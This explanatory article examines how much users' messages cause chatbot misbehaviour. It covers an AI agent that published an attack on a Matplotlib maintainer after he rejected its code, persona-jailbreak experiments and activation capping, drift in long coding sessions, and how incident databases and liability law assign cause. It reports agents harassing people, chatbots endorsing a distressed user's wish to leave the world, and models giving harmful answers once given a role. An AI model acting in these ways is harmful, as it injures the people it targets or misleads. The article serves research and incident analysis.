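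A standing description is harder to assess than a request because it affects thousands of actions, most of them harmless. Researchers could test its effect by giving the same models the same rejection many times with OpenClaw's default file and many times with MJ Rathbun's, then comparing how often the models attack. Removing only "don't stand down" from Rathbun's file would show what that line contributed. The test could only approximate the original incident, since no outsider knows which model wrote the post.

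Fraser and the Reddit users chose to talk to Copilot and received its abuse themselves, whereas Shambaugh was not using MJ Rathbun. The attack would not have happened without his rejection of the agent's code, but he was applying his project's rule to a stranger's proposal. One reader told him that he could have avoided the drama by rejecting the code for its performance rather than for who had submitted it. That reader may be right, but this does not make Shambaugh responsible for the attack, just as the user who corrected Bing about the year was not responsible for its scolding. Matplotlib's maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including anyway.

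Allowing for elicitation therefore has a different effect in the Matplotlib case. When a chatbot insults the person who provoked it, attributing less to the system means attributing more to the person insulted. To the extent that MJ Rathbun's file explains its behavior, attribution shifts to the agent's owner, and Shambaugh's share stays the same. Liability law also separates an injured person's own fault from a third party's. Nor did the harm to Shambaugh depend on his having agreed to anything. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

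The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists an unknown person and MJ Rathbun as deployers, and includes SOUL.md among the systems involved. It lists the operator and the model as unidentified. The owner's anonymous statement did not change that, and Shambaugh chose not to publish the few clues he had found to the owner's location. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias cited the case when he asked whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment. Matias (2026) expects both unintentional and directed harassment to become more common. To tell the two apart, a collector would need the owner's messages and the dated versions of the agent's file, which only the owner could have supplied in this case.

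## Experiments on what moves a chatbot out of its usual character

Researchers who run a model themselves can rerun a conversation with one message changed, which none of the people who received threats or declarations of love could do. The most detailed study of this kind, *The Assistant Axis* by Lu and colleagues, used Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

### Measuring distance from the assistant

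Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. To find the direction in these activations that tracks how close a model is to its default assistant character, Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five instructions for playing each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, including one about its opinion of people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers in which the model did not play the role, and collected another 1,200 from the model behaving normally.

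They averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other:

v = ā_default − ā_roles,

where ā_default is the average for the normal answers and ā_roles the average across the roles that the model played fully. The result, v, is the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on it is the projection ⟨h, v⟩ of its own average activation h. A high value means that the model's internal activity resembles its normal answers, and a low value means that it resembles role-play. The position does not identify the character. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant.

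Subtracting any two averages gives a direction, so the researchers had to check that this one meant something. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the main way in which the roles differed, and it gave much the same direction. They also added multiples of v to the activations while a model was replying. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and pushed slightly away from the assistant, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. Larger pushes away from the assistant tended to produce mystical or theatrical prose. Pushes towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers under a persona jailbreak. These effects show that the direction helps to cause the behaviour.

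### Which conversations moved the models

Lu and colleagues then ran conversations with the models, without a system prompt, on four subjects: coding, writing, the user's emotional troubles, and the nature of AI. For each subject, they invented five users with 20 topics each, for a total of 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with three AI models playing the user, in case one behaved unusually.

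Coding and writing conversations kept all three models near their usual position. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved them well away from it without any jailbreak attempt, whichever model played the user.

To find out which messages mattered, the researchers converted about 15,000 user messages per model into numbers representing their meaning and used these to predict the position of the next reply. The predictions explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation, the figure given earlier (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77). The same method barely predicted how far a reply had moved from the previous one (R² of 0.10). They concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

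| Messages that moved the models away | Messages that kept them in character |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on its own workings | Setting a limited task, such as writing a checklist |
| Demanding to know what it experiences | Asking a technical question |
| Asking for a particular voice in a piece of writing | Asking for edits |
| Disclosing emotional distress | Asking how to do something practical |

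The first two entries on the left would cover many of Roose's questions to Bing.

An R² of 0.77 does not mean that users caused 77 per cent of the drift. A user complains that a chatbot is "still hedging" only after it has hedged, so the latest message partly reflects the earlier conversation. The calculation also pooled the four subjects, so part of the R² may only reflect differences between subjects, such as between a coding question and a confession. Still, a coder who can read only one message before a strange reply should read the one immediately before it.

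### From another character to a harmful answer

Lu and colleagues tested how often a change of character leads to harm by giving three models 1,100 harmful questions, each paired with an instruction to play someone likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when they received the questions alone.

The DAN screenshots could not provide this comparison, in which only the requested persona changed. Adding the persona made a harmful answer at least 14 times as likely. For these models, the user's request was plainly a large part of the cause. But the developers had also released models whose usual behavior a paragraph of role-play could override most of the time.

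The researchers also tested whether distance from the assistant matters in itself. They opened 2,750 conversations by giving the model one of the 275 roles and an innocuous question, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions in turn. The further the first reply lay from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation (the square of the correlation). The role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

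These openings assigned a character, so the correlation is evidence about requested personas. It doesn't directly measure what happens when a model has drifted from its usual character during a conversation about someone's grief.

The researchers also measured how much harm they could prevent by holding the activations in their normal range. At selected layers they applied

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

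with v scaled to length 1 and τ as the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, a reply at 7 stays where it is, while a reply at 3 moves up to 5. In Qwen and Llama this cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, without hurting the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

Changing only the system therefore prevented more than half of the harmful answers. Even a full 60 per cent reduction from the lowest rate, 65.3 per cent, would leave a rate of about 26 per cent. Either the axis misses part of what makes an answer harmful, or the limit was too loose to prevent the remaining harmful answers.

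### Three sources of drift

Lu and colleagues drew their three sources of drift (a single jailbreak, slow escalation and the content itself) from a handful of longer conversations. In the insider-trading example, the jailbreak moved Qwen far from the assistant persona in its first reply.

In a case of slow escalation, a user discussed AI consciousness with Qwen and kept rejecting its cautious answers until it gave up the caution. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The user pushed hard, but a person who did so out of sincere belief would not have been trying to make Qwen misbehave.

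The content of one conversation moved Llama out of its usual character. A user in distress told Llama they were growing attached to it. Llama first said it was there to assist, later claimed a special bond, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind without recognising that this might refer to suicide. Lu and colleagues find shifts caused by a conversation's content especially worrying because the user has not sought unsafe replies.

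Coders can use these categories as a list of things to look for, but not as a measure of how common each one is, because the researchers or an AI model played the users and set out to imitate behaviour that might cause trouble. Escalation and content are also hard to separate. Qwen's believer and Llama's lonely user both escalated by saying what such a person might well say.

Real conversations show a similar pattern, though the evidence comes only from users who reported psychological harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained 391,562 messages from 19 such users. Where they could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages.

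That looks like elicitation, but the users may have been responding to the chatbot's earlier advances. Moore and colleagues measured which messages occurred near each other, so it would take an experiment to tell which side was leading. In these logs, romantic messages from either side also predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long.

### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is a short session for programmers who now work with an AI agent for hours. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how such long sessions affect a model's manner. They used a real session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They took the text leading up to 12 points in the session, added a personal question, such as which programming language the model liked best, and gave the result to 23 models from ten organisations.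 Each question went into a separate copy of the session text, so it could not influence later answers.

For comparison, the models received the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0, for one that had left the assistant's usual manner, to 3, for one that fully kept it. The drift gap is

Δ = average score after filler − average score after the coding session.

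It was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. The table gives results for those 17 and four of the other six on five questions about coding and the model itself.

| Model | After filler | After coding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A small gap does not always mean a model behaves like the standard assistant. Opus 4.1 hardly changed, but it scored lower than Haiku after either text.

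The drift was mild. A model that normally disclaimed any preferences might say that it loved Python, but its answers about who it was changed little. The benchmark measured tone and stated preferences, not hostility.

In the Assistant Axis study, the latest message seemed to matter most, but it varied along with everything before it. Ding and colleagues addressed this by keeping the question the same and changing only the earlier text. The answers still changed, so the earlier text had an effect of its own. No particular exchange seems to have been responsible, since shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had a comparable effect.

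Drift also did not build up steadily. Across 57 sessions, it was present at the first measuring point and declined slightly afterwards. Programming tools often replace old text with a summary to save space, and 169 such replacements changed the average gap by only 0.03. A coder should not assume that the model has drifted further by message 1,000 than by message 100.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Over the 57 sessions, the average gap for the main model tested was 0.165, and five models acting as judges disagreed even about its direction. Most of the 23 models were also continuing text written by Claude, so some may have been imitating Claude's manner rather than departing from their own. Newer models differ just as widely, with a September 2026 addition reporting a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

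### When the surrounding software changes the character

A persona can also disappear for a reason that can't be learned from the user or the transcript. In February 2026, after a series of automated check-ins, an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and a customised version of OpenClaw, began to speak of Paul as somebody else. The repeated check-ins were not the cause, although Fraile Navarro (2026) first suspected them in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*. With Paul's instructions in place, 46 tests, including a replay of the original conversation, produced no failures.

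The fault was in the software, which sent Paul's instructions when a session began but left them out whenever it resumed. Fraile Navarro reproduced this and saw failures in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the instructions every time. A friendly exchange with the user could temporarily make up for the missing instructions, and Paul's persona survived the next turn in all 20 sessions that included one.

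Paul reverted towards the default assistant, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues call persona drift. Requested personas often fade in this direction. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic became less so over 100 turns, and models told to be cold became warmer. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play students with attention problems in 1,200 conversations, and found that reminders slowed the fading but didn't stop it. If a user asks for a cruel character at the start and the chatbot is still cruel a hundred turns later, the first request may not fully explain the cruelty.

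### Models talking with no human present

In 2025 Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, drifted into thanking one another and then into spiritual language and strings of symbols, which researchers call the "spiritual bliss" state. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for this state in seven models from several companies. Two copies of each model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" with no task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there, while the other three models mostly did not.

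No user provoked these models, but the researchers' instructions influenced the conversations by inviting the models to explore, and each copy acted as the user for the other. The experiment establishes that a model can escalate a conversation as well as respond to escalation. Only some of the seven models did this under the same conditions, which points to differences between them.

The spiritual state was not dangerous either. Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked harmful science questions after the conversations, and the share of safe answers rose in every model that had room to improve. It rose more after conversations that had reached the spiritual state, though those came mainly from different models, and in DeepSeek's case a conversation about arithmetic also helped. This is hard to reconcile with the link between distance from the assistant and harm, unless the kind of character matters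 more than the distance, as the angel and demon results also suggested.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied how much one model changes another. They staged 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and represented the style and content of each final message as a point in space. Copies of one model debating each other tended to finish in a region typical of that model. When model A instead debated model B, its movement towards B was

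α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²,

where s_A and s_B are the points at which each finishes against its own copy, and m is where A finishes against B. A value of 0 means that B did not draw A towards itself at all, and 1 means that A moved the whole distance in B's direction. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.266. On average, two different models finished 23.6 per cent closer together than they would have if each had debated itself.

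The models picked up traits from each other, including flattery and remarks about the conversation itself, but not threats. But if models differ this much in how far a conversation partner can change their behavior, they probably also differ in how far a user can. Two chatbots that receive the same provocation may therefore deserve different entries in an incident record.

### Repeated rejection without a requested character

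The experiment closest to an unrequested outburst used very mild provocation. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models number puzzles with no solution and told them, in neutral words, that each answer was wrong and to try again. Another model scored the replies for expressed frustration from 0 to 10.

Over eight turns, more than 70 per cent of the runs with Google's Gemma 3 27B reached a score of 5 or higher. The figure was below 1 per cent for every model tested outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's worst replies deteriorated into capitals, apologies and rows of sad faces. Gemini Flash also berated itself, but more coherently, much as Gemini had when it called itself a disgrace over a coding bug.

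The rejections contributed to Gemma's frustration, as its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. But other models received the same rejections and stayed calm, so most of the difference must come from the models. Soligo and colleagues traced this difference to post-training. Before that stage, Gemma expressed about as much frustration as Qwen and OLMo. Post-training raised it in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Further training on only 280 pairs of answers reduced the share of Gemma's replies showing high frustration from 35 to 0.3 per cent across the tests.

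This is good evidence that a user can trigger an outburst with ordinary messages, and that a developer can often remove the weakness. However, the outbursts were self-reproach, and no one has tested whether the same training fault could make a model hostile to its user.

### Why these tests can miss a sudden threat

None of this work explains Gemini's message to the Michigan student. If anything, the Assistant Axis results make the message more surprising, since the student was mostly giving Gemini limited tasks of the kind that kept the tested models in character. But those models did not include Gemini, any of the most advanced models, or any that used step-by-step reasoning.

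Even when the model is the same, its behaviour in a test may differ from its behaviour in the product. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 simulated conversations with ChatGPT, some through the public website and some through the interface that programmers use. With GPT-4o, the programmers' interface produced nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other unwanted behaviour as the website. When the team retested the same interface two months later, the behaviour reversed completely.

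Threats are also so rare that these experiments could easily miss them, as could anyone who resends the student's last prompt. If a model made one threat per million replies, the roughly 15,000 replies that Lu and colleagues collected from each model would have had about a 1.5 per cent chance of including one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution to this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each of many test prompts is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then use the trend among the most dangerous prompts to forecast the risk from a larger number. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. A developer could use such forecasts to estimate how often homework questions lead to threats. OpenAI has tried a more direct method, simulating how people use a released model, but *Quantifying Behavioral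 Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

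## How incident databases record the user's part

Unlike researchers, people who code incidents cannot rerun a conversation, and they usually have only press reports and a form with fixed fields. The main coding schemes have no dedicated field for user elicitation, so coders can record a user's provocation only in fields designed for other purposes, such as the main cause, the intent or the parties involved.

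### Cause and intent in the MIT taxonomy

The codes on Incidents 420 and 845 come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks drawn from many sources. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines the Entity field as "which, if any, entity is presented as the main cause of the risk", with the options AI, Human and Other. AI covers the system's own decisions and actions, including generating harmful content. Human covers choosing poor training data, malicious design and "improper use of AI systems". Because Human includes both developers' mistakes and users' misuse, a coder who selects it is not necessarily saying that the user caused the risk.

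The Intent field records whether reports present the risk as "an expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal". The definition does not specify whose goal. Its example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone programmed to deceive, which suggests the developer's goal, but a user's goal fits the wording equally well. DAN's endorsement of violence was what the user wanted but not what OpenAI wanted, so a coder could mark it as intentional or unintentional depending on whose goal they use.

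The word "presented" makes sense for a catalogue of risks, where a coder has to report how a document describes each one. For an incident, the code then depends on how journalists describe the event, so a different headline could change the code without any new facts.

A language model assigns the codes. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes his program, which uses a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in two steps. The model first reads the raw reports, summarises the incident and chooses the codes for cause and type of risk. It then rates the severity of the harm from a structured list that omits the reports' commentary, which Mylius had found contributed to misclassifications. The model still reads the commentary when it chooses the causal codes, although remarks about a rogue chatbot or a cunning user seem at least as likely to distort its judgement of cause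 as its judgement of severity. The program stores a short justification for every choice, so its maintainers can at least check what influenced each one.

### The same codes for DAN and the Gemini threat

In the AI Incident Database, Incident 420 covers DAN and other ways around ChatGPT's filters. Incident 845, *Google's Gemini Allegedly Generates Threatening Response in Routine Query*, covers the threat to the Michigan student. The program gave both records the same codes.

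| Field | Code in both records | Why it can fit DAN | Why it can fit the Gemini threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | ChatGPT generated the harmful content | Gemini generated the threat |
| Intent | Unintentional | OpenAI did not want such replies | Google did not want the threat, and the student had not visibly asked for it |
| Timing | Post-deployment | The public was already using ChatGPT | The public was already using Gemini |
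| Type of risk | Exposure to toxic content | Some replies were hateful or violent | The reply was abusive |

None of these codes is plainly wrong. The program could also have coded DAN's main cause as Human, since inventing a character to get around a filter is arguably improper use. It could have coded the type of risk as security vulnerabilities and attacks, which the taxonomy defines to include "system manipulation causing unsafe outputs or behavior". That describes a jailbreak well, but the program can assign only one type, and it assigned the one that describes the content.

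An analyst who counts incidents by these codes may overestimate how often chatbots turn hostile without provocation. On the database's page for the taxonomy, 699 of 988 incidents have AI as the main cause and 560 are unintentional, so between 271 (699 + 560 − 988) and 560 incidents have both codes. If the analyst assumes that all of these systems went wrong in ordinary use, they will treat DAN as a spontaneous failure like Gemini's threat. The codes do not show how many other incidents in the group depended on what a user requested.

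Comparisons over time are no more reliable, because the program coded the similar Dan trend of 2024 as Human. An analyst might conclude that the blame had moved from chatbots to people.

The record of Gemini's threat contains the evidence needed to tell it apart from DAN. An editor's note links to the full conversation, and the user does not ask for abuse in any of the 20 prompts. However, the program works from the attached reports, in this case two news articles, so the prompts probably had no effect on the codes. Google also hosts the conversation on its own website, so the record would lose this evidence if Google took the page down.

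Incident 420 still had these codes in November 2025, and Incident 845 had them in July 2026, but they may change. In June 2026 the team behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which displays the program's results, announced that it would reclassify the whole database with a different model and revised instructions. By November, MIT described about half of all incidents as intentional, compared with 42 per cent on the database's page. The difference could come from new incidents as easily as from new codes for old ones, so published counts should include the date of the data.

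### CSET's questions about intent and testing

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote two taxonomies that human annotators have applied to part of the AI Incident Database. The first, described on the database's *CSETv0* page, has a field called "Probable level of intent". Annotators choose "Deliberate or expected" if the system very probably "acted more or less as expected" from the point of view of someone responsible for it. They choose "Accident" if the harm very probably "arose from the system acting in an unexpected way", and "Unclear" if the evidence is thin or contradictory. Of 100 incidents, they coded 72 as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as deliberate or expected.

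This definition is clearer than MIT's about whose expectations count. Another field defines the responsible parties as those who had operational control over the system, or who controlled those who did. For DAN, that would normally mean OpenAI, so DAN would count as an accident, like Gemini's threat. A coder could argue that a user who rewrites a chatbot's character has taken some operational control, but the taxonomy doesn't cover this case.

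The same taxonomy lets annotators give "Robustness" as a cause when a system "operated unsafely" because of its environment or the inputs it received. A DAN prompt is such an input, and so is the stray word "Listen" in the student's last message, if it helped set off the threat. The code records a weakness in how the system handles inputs, but not whether the input was an attack or a badly pasted quiz.

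The second edition of CSET's taxonomy dropped the question about probable intent. The nearest replacement on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page is "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" That question is about the intent of the system's makers and operators, and the answer is no for both ChatGPT and Gemini.

Annotators using the second edition record whether an event was a test or demonstration, with separate questions for tests by users and tests by developers or researchers. An annotator could answer yes for DAN to a test by users in operational conditions, meaning on the product as the public used it, but would answer no for the student's homework. This is the only CSET question that would clearly separate the two incidents, but neither record has any CSET codes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth,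 Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 annotators had applied the second edition to 214 of more than 750 incidents.

People also ask for personas for reasons other than testing. The Chinese women who used Dan did so for company, so annotators would give their conversations the same answer as the student's. Roose was testing Bing, but the instructions group journalists with developers, so his probing would fall under a different question from a DAN user's. One instruction also contradicts its own question, because it tells annotators to answer yes about operational conditions when the test took place in controlled conditions. CSET uses the answers to judge whether harm was to be expected in that setting and does not use them to judge cause.

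### Use and malfunction in the OECD's monitor

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident, without reference to intent, as an event in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" directly or indirectly causes harm. The harm must be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard.

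Under this definition, harm from a DAN reply could count as a result of use, and harm from Gemini's threat as a result of malfunction. Collecting both kinds of incident is reasonable, because people need protection from both, but the definition doesn't require anyone to say whether the harm resulted from use or malfunction.

The OECD monitor's entry *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability*, for example, covers research showing that prompts could get dangerous and illegal content from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The AI-generated explanation classifies this as an incident because harmful output is "a realized harm, not just a potential one", and attributes it to the system's "malfunction or misuse". Yet the entry's summary describes an imminent risk "if exploited". By the OECD's definitions, a researcher who obtains a dangerous answer and publishes a warning has found a hazard,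 unless the answer leads to harm. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's entries as its official views.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini filters out events that seem unrelated, and GPT-4o classifies the rest as incidents or hazards. The models then classify each news article about an event, and the event gets the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event is labeled a hazard. The label of a jailbreak can therefore depend on how many articles describe it as if harm had already happened.

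The monitor generates the summary when it adds an event, and collects articles for only four days after the event first appears. Four days is often too short to establish the user's part. The owner of the Matplotlib agent, for example, came forward about a week after the attack. The OECD acknowledges that articles published after the four days are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

### When a demonstration is only an issue

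The AI Incident Database has stricter rules for demonstrations, at least in writing. In December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release, McGregor and colleagues added a separate category, "issues," for alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected". One of their examples was a report that small changes to street signs could fool machine-learning systems. They did not consider it an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness.

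The current rules cover chatbots in more detail. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to presume that a proof-of-concept attack is not an incident unless it led to harm or credibly came close. They add that a false or offensive reply is not automatically an incident, and that editors should look for further consequences, such as someone relying on the reply or suffering psychological injury.

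Under these rules, a DAN screenshot that harmed nobody would be an issue. Gemini's threat is more plausibly an incident because it frightened the student who received it. The rules therefore reflect the user's part indirectly, since people are less likely to be harmed by replies they requested. But if someone built a bomb from DAN's instructions, that would be an incident even though the user had asked for them. An unprompted threat that only amused its recipient might not qualify.

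The guide applies to new records by default and leaves older ones to organised clean-up projects. Until editors review records like Incident 420, the number of recorded jailbreak incidents could fall because the rules have changed, even if chatbots are no harder to jailbreak.

Editors use a but-for test to decide whether an AI system is implicated in an event, but Atherton and McGregor do not ask them to apply it to the user's message. Atherton and McGregor suggest classing events as misuse, failure or security problems. Security problems include cases where someone bypasses a system's safeguards. DAN would fall under security and the Gemini threat under failure. These categories are optional aids to analysis, and an event can fall under more than one.

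Editors can also record a user in the field for deployers. The guide defines deployers to include anyone who "intentionally used the system" in the event, so editors could list DAN's users there, as they did for the Dan trend of 2024. But the literal definition also covers a student who intentionally used Gemini for his homework, and listing both as deployers would put them back in the same category.

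### Whether coders agree on cause and intent

A well-defined field is of little use if coders apply it differently. Paeth and colleagues report that CSET reduced disagreement between annotators by refining its definitions and examples, but could not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. They also note that the but-for question often cannot be answered.

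MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) comes closest to measuring agreement on cause and intent. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately coded 10 incidents from the database, then agreed on a final set of codes. Eight language models coded the same incidents. On the causal taxonomy, every model matched the agreed codes clearly more often than the two reviewers had at first matched each other.

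This is less reassuring than it sounds, because MIT combined three causal codes per incident into one score, the percentage of exact matches. One of the three is timing, and 97 per cent of all incidents in the database are post-deployment. Coders can agree on that without understanding anything about a case. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for such easy matches:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

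where p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance. Two coders who chose at random, in the proportions found in the database, would match 58 per cent of the time on the main cause, 50 per cent on intent and 94 per cent on timing. The average is 67 per cent. If real coders matched 80 per cent of the time, kappa would be only about 0.39. These figures are a rough guide, since MIT chose its 10 incidents to cover every broad type of risk, but they illustrate how a high percentage can hide weak agreement on cause and intent.

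The comparison also favours the models. MIT compared their codes with those the reviewers had agreed on after discussion, which would have removed some individual mistakes, but it compared each reviewer's codes with the other's unrevised ones. The reviewers could use only the news reports, so the exercise tested how consistently people and models interpreted those reports. If a report left out the user's provocation, they could all agree perfectly on the wrong cause.

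*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared four people's ratings of harm in chatbot incidents with a language model's. A better test of how coders record the user's part would give them the same threatening reply after different user messages, some innocent and some provocative, and check whether their codes for cause and intent changed.

### Proposals for recording prompts and transcripts

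*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) offers a taxonomy that separates cases like DAN from cases like the Gemini threat. It classifies 202 privacy and ethical incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, and has one type for "deliberate bypassing of AI safeguards" and another for false, unexpected or disappointing behaviour by an AI. An incident can have several causes and several responsible entities, including end-users, so a coder does not have to choose between the user and the system. Roose's conversation would still be hard to place, because only part of it involved deliberate bypassing.

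Sidhu and colleagues propose a report form with a box for "User behaviour" among the suspected contributing factors. Reporters can tick it alongside boxes for the model, the system and the deployment context, and must also describe the factors they suspect. The form has separate entries for a system's intended and actual use, which would help in coding requested personas. But reporters could tick the "User behaviour" box for a DAN prompt, a correction about the year or a confession of grief, so an analyst would still have to read the description.

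*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) requires information about how an AI agent failed. It links each incident within its scope to one or more entries in a list of agent security problems from OWASP, a software-security organisation. General databases may mention such facts in prose or in an optional taxonomy, but their core forms don't require them. The same is arguably true of a user's prompts, which a database will record consistently only if its form requires them.

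Any new field in the AI Incident Database would have to follow the database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), under which categories should describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties". A field called "user provocation" might break this rule, but a field recording whether the user asked for the type of content that appeared should be acceptable, because it describes the conversation without judging the user.

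Regulators may eventually obtain more evidence than public databases can. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which would commit signatories to describe the outputs that led to a serious incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". Those factors include the user's messages. But the EU's AI Act limits "serious incidents" to events such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights, so most insults and threats from chatbots would not trigger a report.

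Sidhu and colleagues also want developers and deployers to log inputs, outputs, and the model's version and settings, which would answer many of the questions the Gemini case left open. They recommend collecting as little sensitive information as possible, including health information. These aims conflict when a distressed user's disclosures have helped draw a chatbot out of character, because the most private messages may also be the best evidence of what caused the reply. The access controls they propose would let an investigator read such a conversation without publishing it.

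## How liability law treats a user's own fault

Incident databases have no settled way to record a user's provocation, but courts have long had to decide what a manufacturer owes to someone who misused its product. They rely mainly on two ideas. A manufacturer is responsible for foreseeable misuse, meaning misuse it should have expected. Under comparative fault, an injured person who was partly to blame receives less money. Both ideas are now central to lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over a teenager's death.

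### Wrong uses and shared fault

Because people stand on chairs, a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective, even though its maker meant it only for sitting. Under a similar test in California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, a product has a defective design if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, including under any misuse the maker could reasonably have foreseen. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the family in Raine v. OpenAI makes this kind of argument about ChatGPT.

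If the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not have foreseen it, a California jury can treat it as the sole cause of the injury, and the maker owes nothing. "Sole cause" here is a conclusion about legal responsibility, since the injury may have required the product as well as the misuse. A coder who copied the phrase into an incident record would be claiming that nothing but the misuse caused the injury.

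Comparative fault applies when the maker is liable but the injured person was also careless. The award is

A = D × (1 − f),

where D is the total damage in money and f is the injured person's share of the fault. If a jury puts the damage at $1,000,000 and the user's share at 30 per cent, the user receives $700,000. With a share of 60 per cent, the user would receive $400,000 in California but nothing in the many American states that bar claimants who are mostly at fault.

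California's Supreme Court extended this rule to defective products in Daly v. General Motors (1978). A driver had died after falling from a car with an allegedly faulty door latch, and there was evidence that he had been drinking and had not fastened his shoulder harness. The court held that a driver's carelessness could reduce the award but did not free the manufacturer from liability for a defective latch.

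The share f measures fault rather than causal influence, so it could be zero for a distressed user who draws a chatbot out of character by confiding in it. California juries compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age. A 16-year-old and a 40-year-old could therefore bear different shares of the fault for typing the same message, even if it had the same effect on the model.

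### The European Union's rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law, as EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* notes. Because developers update chatbots so often, lawyers may dispute whether a particular version came before or after that date.

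A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". The European Commission's 2022 proposal referred to foreseeable "use and misuse", according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. The final article omits "misuse", but under the preamble foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the predictable behaviour of children.

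This covers a student who pastes a badly formatted quiz into Gemini, but it is less clear whether it covers a user who enters a DAN prompt. By February 2023 OpenAI had good reason to expect more DAN prompts, but a court might still consider it unreasonable for a user to order a chatbot to ignore its rules and then complain about the result.

Under the directive, if a defect and the injured person's own fault both caused the damage, a court may reduce the maker's liability or reject the claim. The preamble gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. But if a third party contributed instead, for example by exploiting a security weakness, the maker remains fully liable to the injured person.

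| Who suffers the damage | What contributed besides the defect | Maker's liability to that person |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The user's own fault | A court may reduce or reject it |
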